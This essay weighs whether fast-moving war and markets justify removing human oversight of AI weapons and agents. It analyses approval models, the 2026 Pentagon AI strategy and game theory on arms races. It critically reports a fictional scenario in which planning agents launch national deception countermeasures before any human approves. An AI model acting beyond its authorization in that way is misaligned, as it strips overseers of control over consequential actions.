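# Does the speed of war and markets justify removing human oversight of AI?

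## What human oversight means when decisions are fast

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people approve, watch, limit or report what automated systems do. In most settings, the time this takes is an ordinary drawback. In war and financial markets it can decide the outcome, because a missile may arrive or a price may move before anyone responds. Navies have dealt with this problem for decades. The U.S. Navy says the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, was first installed on a ship in 1980. Officials and strategists now apply similar reasoning to drones, targeting software and the rules under which developers build such systems.

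If a rival's machines act in seconds, must a state let its own machines act without human oversight? A trading firm faces a similar question whenever a competitor's software reacts faster than its own staff can. The answer depends largely on what "human oversight" means, because people use the term for at least four requirements that take very different amounts of time.

### Four requirements and what they cost

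One example is the Phalanx, a weapon that does alone what separate systems usually do, from search and threat evaluation to firing and ceasing fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. In the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) writes that the Navy's guns and missiles of this type exist for responses that must be faster than a human can react. The market example is a hypothetical market-making algorithm, a program that constantly offers to buy and to sell a share, earns the small gap between the two prices, and changes its offers within a millisecond of any news.

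The strictest requirement is that a person approve each action before the system can take it, which engineers and lawyers call having a human in the loop. In the Phalanx's manual mode, for example, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. The operator then has to do all of their thinking within the decision window, the time between detecting a threat or opportunity and the last moment at which acting still helps. This requirement would come close to banning the market-making algorithm, because if a trader needs two seconds to confirm a new price, faster competitors have two seconds to trade against the old one. But a pension fund that sells a large holding over a week could have a person approve every order and lose almost nothing, so the burden depends on the trading strategy rather than on markets as such.

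Under supervision with a veto, also called a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx works this way in automatic mode. So does the Sea Sparrow, a defensive missile for ships, whose crew mans its fire control only to intervene in an automatic process, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). In the trading firm, someone watches the running profit and loss and has a button that cancels every offer. Supervision adds no delay, since the machine does not wait for the person. But the supervisor must notice, understand and act before the harm is done, and with an algorithm that trades in milliseconds, the button can only limit how many bad trades follow the first.

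Approval before fielding takes far longer but doesn't delay the action itself. The Navy tested the Phalanx gun at sea aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, a year before production started and three years before the first installation. Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Similarly, a trading firm's risk staff can run a new algorithm on past data before they let it trade. The drawback is that a competitor may get the idea to market first, or a ship may sail without the gun.

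Disclosure means that a developer, trader or armed force must tell a regulator, a legislature or the public what a system is or did, usually afterwards. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten AI projects at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Congress can learn this without delaying the use of any weapon. Disclosure need not delay larger decisions either. A president who creates a new combatant command, such as the one the Pentagon now plans for autonomous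 warfare, has 60 days after its establishment to notify Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Disclosure delays action only when a rule requires it beforehand. Rivals can also read what is published, but that concern is about secrecy rather than speed, and a reporting rule can address it with closed hearings or delayed release.

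### A missile at 25 kilometres

Human approval uses some of the little time a defender has. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. The missile would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

The crew cannot use all of that, because some time goes on identifying the object and preparing to launch. *Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook by Boord and Hoffman, uses a system reaction time of 10 seconds in a worked example, during which a missile at the speed of sound covers 3.43 km. The interceptor must then reach the missile at a safe distance. For the Sea Sparrow, the National Academies give a best interception range of 1.5 to 6.5 km, with flight times of 6 to 25 seconds. Suppose the crew waits as long as it can and hits the missile at 1.5 km, and the person who approves the shot takes 10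 seconds. That approval time is a guess, and a generous one if he only presses a button.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Detection until the missile is 1.5 km away | 78 s | 23.5 s |
| Left after identification and launch (10 s) and interceptor flight (6 s) | 62 s | 7.5 s |
| Left after human approval (10 s) | 52 s | 2.5 s too late |

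A person can approve the shot at the slow missile, and there may well be time for a second shot if the first one misses. A person's approval would come too late to stop the fast missile.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The approval is late by only half a second if the reaction time is 8 seconds, the figure for a hypothetical air defence system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998). If the radar picks up the fast missile at 27.5 km instead of 25, there is just enough time for everything. A better sensor, or a picket ship further out, can therefore make time for a human decision. But missiles that skim the sea may escape detection until they are very close, as the National Academies note, and Ousborne, writing on ship self-defence, adds that confined waters near a hostile shore cut the warning time further. RANE's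 *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian missile whose final stage covers the last 10 miles (16 km) in just over 20 seconds. If a ship first sees it at that distance, the same assumptions leave the crew about two seconds for a human decision.

Removing the person does not always make the defence work, either. The Sea Sparrow would need 25 seconds of flight to hit the fast missile at 6.5 km, but the missile passes that point 18.5 seconds after detection. The ship would have to launch before detecting the missile. Changing the approval rule would not help in this case, because the limit is the interceptor's flight time.

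A veto also adds little in the fast case. If the system fires as soon as it has identified the target, the supervisor can object only during the ten seconds that identification takes, and for most of that time he has no more information than the computer.

### Deciding beforehand

Another way to keep human judgment in such a case is to exercise it early. In advance delegation, people set limits (on targets, area, time or loss) and the system acts alone within them. A captain switches the Phalanx to automatic in waters where he expects missiles and switches it off when friendly helicopters are nearby. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, takes the same approach by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. For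 the market-making algorithm, the limits are a list of shares, a maximum holding and a maximum loss. Exchanges add circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone when prices move too far.

People can delegate decisions to a machine with or without supervising it. When nobody can intervene after launch, the human is out of the loop. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes how the Harpy, in its autonomous mode, circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. People choose the region and the library but make no choices after that.

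These labels map only loosely onto official categories. US policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, so the Phalanx in automatic mode counts even with a sailor watching it. A human in the loop corresponds roughly to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The same hardware can be used with a human in the loop or on it. The article's example is the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril, the American arms company that sells it, markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as CSIS in 2022 and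 Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, both point out. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for judgment exercised in advance.

The weakness of advance delegation is that its limits depend on a forecast. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks in the area.

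### Three time scales

Twenty minutes is much longer than the missile example allows. A person could look at a new picture of the tanks and decide again, provided the radio link still works. If jamming has cut the link, there is a case for letting the drones continue alone, but that case rests on the loss of communications and has little to do with the commander's reaction time.

Arguments about speed go wrong most easily when they move between three time scales. A single engagement or trade lasts milliseconds to minutes. A market crisis lasts minutes to days, as does a targeting cycle, in which an armed force finds a target, decides on it, strikes and checks the result. Development and procurement take months or years.

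On the middle scale, much of the delay comes from finding whoever has the authority to decide. That delay can shrink while a person still makes the decision. In December 2025 the Pentagon replaced about ten memoranda on defending its American bases against drones with a single policy, and the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* stresses that commanders on the ground now have the discretion to act ("C-UAS" stands for counter-unmanned aircraft systems). A base commander with that discretion doesn't have to call headquarters first. In a market crisis, a trading halt gives people hours to think that they would not have had while the algorithms kept trading.

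The longest waits are for paperwork. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, and issued a corrected copy by 10 November. The aim is to cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that legal reviews should generally take 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and that officials must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, according to the department's own release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

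That separation is sound. The fact that a missile arrives in 25 seconds is no reason to shorten a legal review from three months to ten days. A reason would have to come from evidence on the review's own timescale, such as drones already flying over bases or an enemy changing its designs every few weeks. Equally, years of careful testing do not give a sailor time to approve a shot. The two timescales are connected in one way. If a review delays an automatic gun by a year, ships have a slower defence against any missile that arrives during that year. This is a real drawback of advance approval. Weighing it requires knowing how likely such an attack is and how many faults the review would have caught, neither of which can be worked out from the missile's speed.

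### Boyd's cycle

The 25-second deadline in the missile example is set by distance and speed, and would be the same if the attacker had fired by hand. The question of what to do when a rival's machines are fast rests on a different idea, that acting sooner than the opponent gives an advantage. Strategists usually trace this idea to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who set it out in briefings from the 1970s onwards.

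Boyd described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now widely known as the OODA loop. A commander sees an enemy column on a road (observation). From what he knows of the ground and the enemy's habits, he concludes that the column is heading for a bridge (orientation). He chooses to shell the bridge (decision) and gives the order (action). He then observes the result, and the cycle starts again. If the enemy completes the cycle in half the time, the column has turned off before the shells land. When the commander gives his next order, he is responding to a move that is already over, and his picture of the battle gets worse with each round. Boyd wanted this effect. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes his advice to operate inside the adversary's loops to "enmesh adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion".

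This reasoning leads easily to automation. If a force needs twelve minutes to complete a cycle and human approval takes ten of them, removing the approval makes the cycle six times as fast.

Boyd's own work supports that step less than people who use it tend to assume. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification of his thinking. In his diagram of the cycle in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation has the most parts: culture, past experience, new information, and analysis. Arrows run from orientation straight to action, bypassing decision, meaning that a well-trained unit can often act without a separate decision. Jim Storr, a British officer, objected altogether to the idea of a closed loop. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its loop would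 take 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster, because they observed and acted continuously and made decisions only occasionally.

*Speed versus Quickness* separates Boyd's "quickness" from raw speed and warns that a focus on absolute speed can mislead. It gives the example of a fight in which one side understands how the other reads the situation and uses that to deceive it. If the deceived side reacts faster, it falls for the deception sooner. Whether human approval is worth the delay in this kind of contest therefore depends on what the person does with the time. If he only confirms what the screen shows, the time is wasted. If he sometimes recognises a decoy, he improves the force's understanding of the situation, and a force that removes him to save time may act quickly on a false picture.

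## How officials and strategists argue for speed over control

Boyd wanted commanders to out-think their opponents, but in the 2010s some strategists who adopted his cycle concluded that people would soon be too slow to take part in it. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, used the word "hyperwar" for conflict in which software does almost all of the observing, deciding and acting. Chinese military writers have discussed a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat between machines becomes too fast for people to follow.

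Both terms are predictions, and an armed force can't work out from a prediction of this sort which safeguard to give up. A navy that expects hyperwar could let its guns fire without human approval, but it could also place radars further out for earlier warning. So it matters whether each writer or official wants to remove a person's approval of each strike, the review of a weapon before it is fielded, testing, or only paperwork.

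### Agentic warfare

A more recent version of the idea concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, wrote in The Economist that with agents "at the helm" an army could go from first strike to victory before a technologically weaker enemy understood that a war had begun. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes the passage. Such agents would presumably choose at least some of the strikes, so Wang comes closer than any official quoted below to giving up human approval of individual strikes. But he describes how a war might go and doesn't propose a rule. The official description of Thunderforge, the Pentagon project in which Scale AI takes part, is more modest: help with planning, decision-support tools, and automated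 workflows.

War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) opens with a fictional scene at an American headquarters in March 2026. An AI agent for logistics detects that the prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan attacked Port Arthur in 1904. A second, for intelligence, finds the evidence inconclusive, but a third, for planning, runs more simulations. About three minutes into the scene, the planning agent alerts the human planners and at the same time prompts other systems to begin "national-level countermeasures", digital smokescreens to hide what the United States is doing.

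The machines in this story act before anyone approves. They carry out a deception operation rather than a strike, but a rival who noticed it might still take it as preparation for war. Nothing in the story requires a decision within three minutes. Commodity prices move over days or weeks, so a planner could spend an hour finding out why two of the agents disagreed. The article's recommendations, which are to use agents in exercises, prepare military data for them and reorganise staffs, are much milder than its opening. Two of the three authors disclose that they are executives at Scale AI and have a commercial interest in the matter.

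### The strategy memo of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) gave the official version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026. He orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". The department must then treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", and officials must accept as given that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

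Hegseth mostly uses "speed" to mean how quickly the department gets new software into use. He wants the latest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. Microsoft took 18 months to make one ChatGPT model available on the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He also wants feedback from users in days and updates that arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of the memo's seven leading projects, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours. These goals concern development and procurement, and don't directly affect how long an operator may look at a target.

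One possible exception is Hegseth's instruction to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure "operational cycle-time" for the leading projects, a term he does not define. It could mean the time between a user's complaint and a software update, or the time between detecting a target and hitting it. If it means the second, every minute a person spends checking a target would worsen the project's score, and a manager would have a reason to shorten the check without being ordered to.

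The phrase "imperfect alignment" is also unclear. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, so Hegseth may be accepting that some military AI will behave in ways nobody wanted. Elsewhere in the memo, though, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in the bureaucratic sense, as when he wants existing AI guidance to agree with his directives, so he may have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. The first reading seems more natural in a document about AI models, and only that reading affects oversight.

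On either reading, the January sentence ranks one risk above the other without estimating either. It does not distinguish a chatbot that drafts supply orders from software that controls a swarm of armed drones, although a mistake by the drone software could be far worse. Taken literally, it leaves officials nothing to weigh. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 is more careful, since it tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use.

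Hegseth wants the department to eliminate "blockers", and his list includes security authorisations for software, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The wording leaves it unclear whether he regards testing itself as a blocker or wants to remove whatever delays it, such as a long wait for a test range. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among those policies. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for defence contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the new approach to shorten the timelines for testing and authorisation. A 30-day target for new models would have much the same effect, because any testing has to fit into the 30 days.

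A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, which makes it easier to set aside review before fielding. The memo also removes a control exercised outside the Pentagon, because Hegseth wants AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He orders officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Holland & Knight notes that this creates tension with the safety guardrails that commercial developers normally apply.

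Hegseth does not ask commanders to stop approving individual strikes. He comes closest with Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Al Majalla takes the phrase as a sign that AI is now part of life-and-death decisions that armed forces once kept it away from. That may be right, but "decision support" still implies that somebody else decides. The strategy also has a classified annex, so we can't tell from the public text what Hegseth has ordered for particular weapons.

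He also does not ask for less disclosure to Congress or the public. He orders monthly progress reports for his deputy and the under secretary for research and engineering, and he wants officials to track and rank AI projects "by speed and impact". He does not name a measure of how often the systems make mistakes, though a broad definition of impact could include one.

### The Quantico speech and the new command

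Hegseth returned to the subject on 30 September 2026 in an address to junior officers and enlisted leaders at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reports that the United States was then seven months into a war with Iran, whose cheap drones had killed American troops. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

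Hegseth's remedy was the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new organisation under a four-star officer that is to spread drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he set a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command and created Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. The National Law Review says the command "remains a concept", and some of the powers Hegseth described for it may need legislation. But West and Strasiser's office already exists and can recommend how the services spend their money on autonomous systems.

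Hegseth's complaint at Quantico was about procurement. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that an armed force needs a system built to adapt. Under what he calls "warfighting acquisition", soldiers would work directly with engineers and companies, and frontline units would have more say over what the Pentagon buys. The case for this is fairly strong, because the unit that flies a drone is the first to find out when an enemy starts jamming its radio, and a purchasing office in Washington may take months to respond. Giving the unit a budget and an engineer shortens that delay without changing who approves strikes.

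Hegseth also spoke about restraints on human commanders in combat. "Clear missions, full hearts, hands untied," he said, according to Daily Excelsior's *Hegseth announces 6 major initiatives to transform US military*. In Bowman (2026), *Hegseth speech leans on culture war flashpoints*, NPR's Pentagon correspondent paraphrases him as saying that lawyers and risk aversion no longer hold commanders back. Legal advice on targets is a form of human oversight, and it takes time, so this claim is about speed and control. But it concerns commanders rather than machines, and a commander freed from these restraints might still want to approve every shot his drones take.

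The speech went further on testing, stating that realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat" will show which autonomous systems deserve rapid expansion, as Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports. In an open letter dated 19 October, West and Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and that "these new systems will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) adds that West and Strasiser will judge success by how fast a unit with a problem receives a working solution, and no longer by paperwork milestones.

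The same letter contains the line "Urgency does not excuse imprecision", which refers mainly to the precision of the planners' own analysis rather than the accuracy of weapons developed in a hurry. The next sentence, also quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, is about working "analytically" with the Joint Staff, the services and the operational units that will try out the systems. This is still a useful commitment, and West and Strasiser insist on evidence from use, not just a completed form.

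Combat is a poor place to collect some of that evidence, though. A unit can easily count how many of its drones reached their targets, but it often can't tell whether a burnt-out truck was carrying soldiers or farmers, because nobody goes to look. A system that attacks too readily could score well on that count, while the faults that matter most for oversight would go unrecorded. When people do discover such a fault in combat, the harm has already happened. A test range avoids both problems because the testers know what every target is.

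A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review. That command would then help judge whether autonomous systems work, even though it would have the strongest interest in fielding them quickly.

### The case for the strategy and the case against it

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the main official defender of the January strategy. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, report his argument that the department has historically deployed too little AI and now needs to integrate it rapidly across its whole workforce.

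The strongest argument for speed is that delay carries its own risks. During a delay, soldiers keep using the old equipment, and some may die for lack of the new. Scripps News reports that American forces in the Middle East have used up hundreds of expensive interceptors against Iranian missiles and drones, and that some attacks still got through. A slow review may also protect people less than it appears to, because developers replace AI models so often that, after a year of checks, the department may have certified a model its supplier no longer offers.

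Both points are good reasons to speed up reviews and to begin with uses where mistakes do little harm. Most of the three million people due to receive AI models under the strategy will presumably use them for office work. Michael's argument is a much weaker reason to skip testing weapons, and it doesn't apply to approving strikes.

Annett and Giordano, who write for the National Defense University, see the strategy as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". This raises what may be the most serious objection, that control can pass to machines without anyone repealing a rule. The memo's incentives push in this direction. Hegseth wants future funding for AI systems to depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they affect missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources, so a commander who prefers to work without the software could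 lose resources.

Suppose an AI agent sorts through 1,000 possible targets and shows a commander 20, with one minute for each. He approves every strike, so there is still a human in the loop. But he never saw the 980 targets the software rejected, and a minute may be too short to question why it selected each of the 20. This objection depends on whether people in his position actually defer to the software, which experiments can test.

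Michael could rightly reply that commanders have always relied on staff officers to decide what reaches them, and a good AI agent might sort targets better than a tired captain. But a commander can ask the captain why he left something out, and knows from experience how far to trust him. Neither is possible with a model that the supplier delivered last month and will replace next month. The 30-day target makes this worse, because people need time to learn where a system fails.

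### The argument as five premises

Nobody quoted so far sets out the whole case for removing human approval from individual strikes. One can put it together from what they write, with some additions:

1. Rivals will let machines make decisions in combat.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Human approval causes the delay that decides the outcome.
4. The errors that follow from removing approval cost less than defeat.
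5. No agreement can bind rivals to keep human approval.

If all five premises are true, a state that keeps human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The strategists and officials give much more support to some premises than to others.

Hegseth comes close to stating the first premise when he refers to "AI-enabled adversaries" and an "AI arms race". But an adversary can use AI to analyse photographs, plan supply routes and fly drones while its officers approve every attack. Evidence for the premise would have to show what rivals delegate to AI, and the size of their AI programmes doesn't show that.

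"Faster" in the second premise can mean two things. Hegseth and the planners of the new command mostly mean adapting faster, so that new software reaches the front before the enemy has learned to counter the old. Allen and Husain mean deciding faster within a fight. An army could adapt quickly by updating its drones every week and still decide slowly because a person approves each strike. Evidence that quick adaptation helped Ukraine supports the case for adapting faster, but it doesn't settle whether armies also need to decide faster.

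The third premise has the least official support. When Hegseth explains why the American armed forces are slow, he blames procurement, certification and paperwork, not the officer who approves a shot. Other obstacles have nothing to do with caution. Scripps News reports that a US Army unit in Europe that had specialised in drone warfare was recently ordered to become an ordinary infantry battalion again, and that members of Congress from both parties asked the Army to explain. Changing how strikes are approved would not have helped that unit. The premise does hold in some cases, such as the faster of the two missiles in the ship example. Anyone who wants to remove human approval more widely has to show that other decisions resemble that one.

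Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is a version of the fourth premise, and the comparison it invites is misleading. Defeat is worse than almost any single error, but removing a safeguard rarely makes the difference between certain defeat and certain victory. It changes the probability of a loss by some amount, and one has to set that change against the added errors. Removing the safeguard is worthwhile if

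(reduction in the probability of a loss) × (cost of the loss) > (added probability of an error) × (cost of the error).

In an invented example, a base faces a 5% chance this year of a drone attack that would kill 20 people. An automatic gun would cut the chance to 2.5%, saving 0.5 lives on average. Fielding it this year means skipping a test, and an untested gun might shoot down a friendly aircraft with 30 people aboard. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is 0.3 lives and the base should take the gun now, but if the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 0.6 lives and the base should wait. Such decisions generally depend on how likely the weapon is to fail, and the test is the best way to find that out. The same calculation applies to removing human approval of individual strikes, where the unknown is how many wrong targets a person would have caught. Errors can also make defeat more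 likely, because a crew whose gun has shot down a friendly helicopter may keep it switched off.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook because Hegseth assumes a race for the foreseeable future and does not discuss whether the competitors could agree on limits. His only mention of diplomacy in the January memo concerns allies and partners. The Straits Times reports that security experts in both the United States and China have called for guardrails on military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons. These calls don't show that either government would keep an agreement, or that the other could verify it. But even if the first four premises are true, the argument still needs the fifth, because if both sides remove human approval, each gives up a safeguard and neither gains a lead in speed. Both might therefore prefer a limit if each could trust the other to observe it.

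## What theory says about races and the value of waiting

The same weighing of losses against errors applies to each alarm that a weapon's operator receives. Dropping case-by-case approval is worthwhile if

q·a·L > (1 − q)·b·H

where q is the share of alarms that are real, a is the share of real threats that get through because of the delay, and L is the loss from each of them. On the right-hand side, b is the share of false alarms on which the system fires only because nobody has to approve, and H is the harm from each wrongful engagement.

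Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0.05, L = 10, b = 0.2 and H = 30. If 90% of alarms are real, the expected loss per alarm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from waiting and 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.6 from not waiting, so approval is worth keeping. If 99% are real, the losses are 0.495 and 0.06, so it isn't. The two losses are equal when about 92% of alarms are real.

The same gun may therefore need approval to fire one week and not the next. In peacetime perhaps one alarm in a hundred is real, and the expected loss from firing without approval is then over a thousand times the expected loss from waiting. During a missile attack nearly all alarms are real. This difference is a good argument for a switch between manual and automatic fire, like the one on the Phalanx, and against a permanent rule either way. But whoever turns the switch has to estimate q, and the estimate is probably least accurate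 in the first hours of a war, when airliners and missiles are in the sky together.

If the missile is so fast that approval always comes too late, a is 1, and automatic fire is better once 37.5% of alarms are real. A reviewer who approves almost everything prevents few mistakes, so b is small. With a back at 0.05, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the threshold from 92% to about 55%. Careless approval is therefore a reason to drop approval, but equally a reason to train the reviewer or give him better information, and the formula doesn't show which is cheaper. It also leaves out real threats that a person wrongly refuses to engage, which one would have to add to a.

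### A queue of cases

Approval can also be slow because cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds per case, and so clears three a minute, while four arrive. After half an hour, 30 cases are waiting, and a new one waits ten minutes before anyone looks at it. A commander who measures only the total time will conclude that human review takes over ten minutes, although each review still takes 20 seconds.

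A second reviewer raises the capacity to six cases a minute. Together they clear the backlog in 15 minutes, and after that a case waits only when several arrive close together. Delay alone therefore doesn't show that review must be removed, because the delay may come from waiting for a reviewer rather than from the review itself.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if a single review takes longer than the time available, such as a 20-second review for a decision due in 15 seconds. Even when there is enough time, a base may have too few reviewers. If 60 drones arrive within a minute and each takes 20 seconds to review, keeping up requires 20 people. The base could still let one person approve a whole group of similar targets, but each target would get a less careful look.

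### When the rival responds

So far we have treated the threat as fixed. But a state that automates its weapons may lead its rival to do the same, and then both face faster attacks. Jervis (1978) gives the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where he argues that a state that makes itself safer often makes others less safe, whether it means to or not. For example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

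Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval of strikes or delegate strikes to machines. The payoffs are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better. T is a state's payoff if only that state delegates.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A delegates | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by delegating whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval and 1 instead of 0 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping approval.

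If T is 2, delegating alone is worse than mutual restraint, perhaps because accidents with a state's own machines outweigh the military advantage. A then wants to keep approval if B keeps it and to delegate if B delegates. Jervis calls this kind of coordination problem a "stag hunt", after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Each state's only reason to delegate is fear that the other will. With these numbers, A should keep approval if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep it.

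The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would cheat even after being reassured, so restraint needs enforcement or a long relationship in which each can punish the other later. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which game a writer assumes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such situations, includes a scenario in which two rivals negotiate over drones that kill without human confirmation. It is a prisoner's dilemma because the scenario's premise is that a state that accelerates alone gains a decisive edge, and that this is its best outcome. Someone who doubts that premise would treat the same negotiation as a different game.

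Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, contributes most to the security dilemma. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Suppose better radars and spare ships raise A's payoff from 0 to 0.8 when it keeps approval and B doesn't. In the stag hunt, A should then keep approval even if there is only a 17% chance that B will. If the payoff rises above 1, A should keep approval whatever B does. A state that fears a rival's fast machines can therefore spend money on surviving the first few minutes, so that it depends less on its own speed.

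It also matters whether others can tell defence from attack. A gun that only shoots down missiles near its own ship threatens nobody's territory, so a navy can automate it without giving a neighbour much reason to automate strikes. A swarm that picks its own targets inland would give that neighbour more reason to do so. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since a fleet with excellent defences can also attack more safely, and Jervis notes that a state's invulnerability may worry other states.

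His best illustration of how people argue themselves into a race is a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would. The argument that we must automate because rivals will has the same gap unless somebody explains why mutual restraint is impossible, which was the fifth premise of the case for speed.

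### Fear of a surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could make two rational sides attack each other when both prefer peace. For example, a householder who meets an armed burglar may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder will.

In the book version of the argument, Schelling (1980) gives peace a value of 1 and simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, with h below 1. There is also some probability P that the other side attacks when it shouldn't, because its leaders are irrational or because somebody sends off the force by mistake. A player who waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph. One who attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

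P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5, each side holds back as long as the risk of being attacked is below 50%. If both sides know the risks, there is no gradual spiral. A rise from 10% to 40% changes neither side's decision, while a rise from 49% to 51% makes both attack. More generally, a player should attack once the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from failing to attack by mistake. The break-even condition for approval has the same structure.

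An autonomous weapon that may launch by mistake raises P, so a state that fields unreliable weapons gives its rival a reason to strike first, even if the rival wants peace. A weapon that is good at surprise attacks raises h, which lowers the risk the other side can tolerate. At h = 0.9, the most it can tolerate is 10%.

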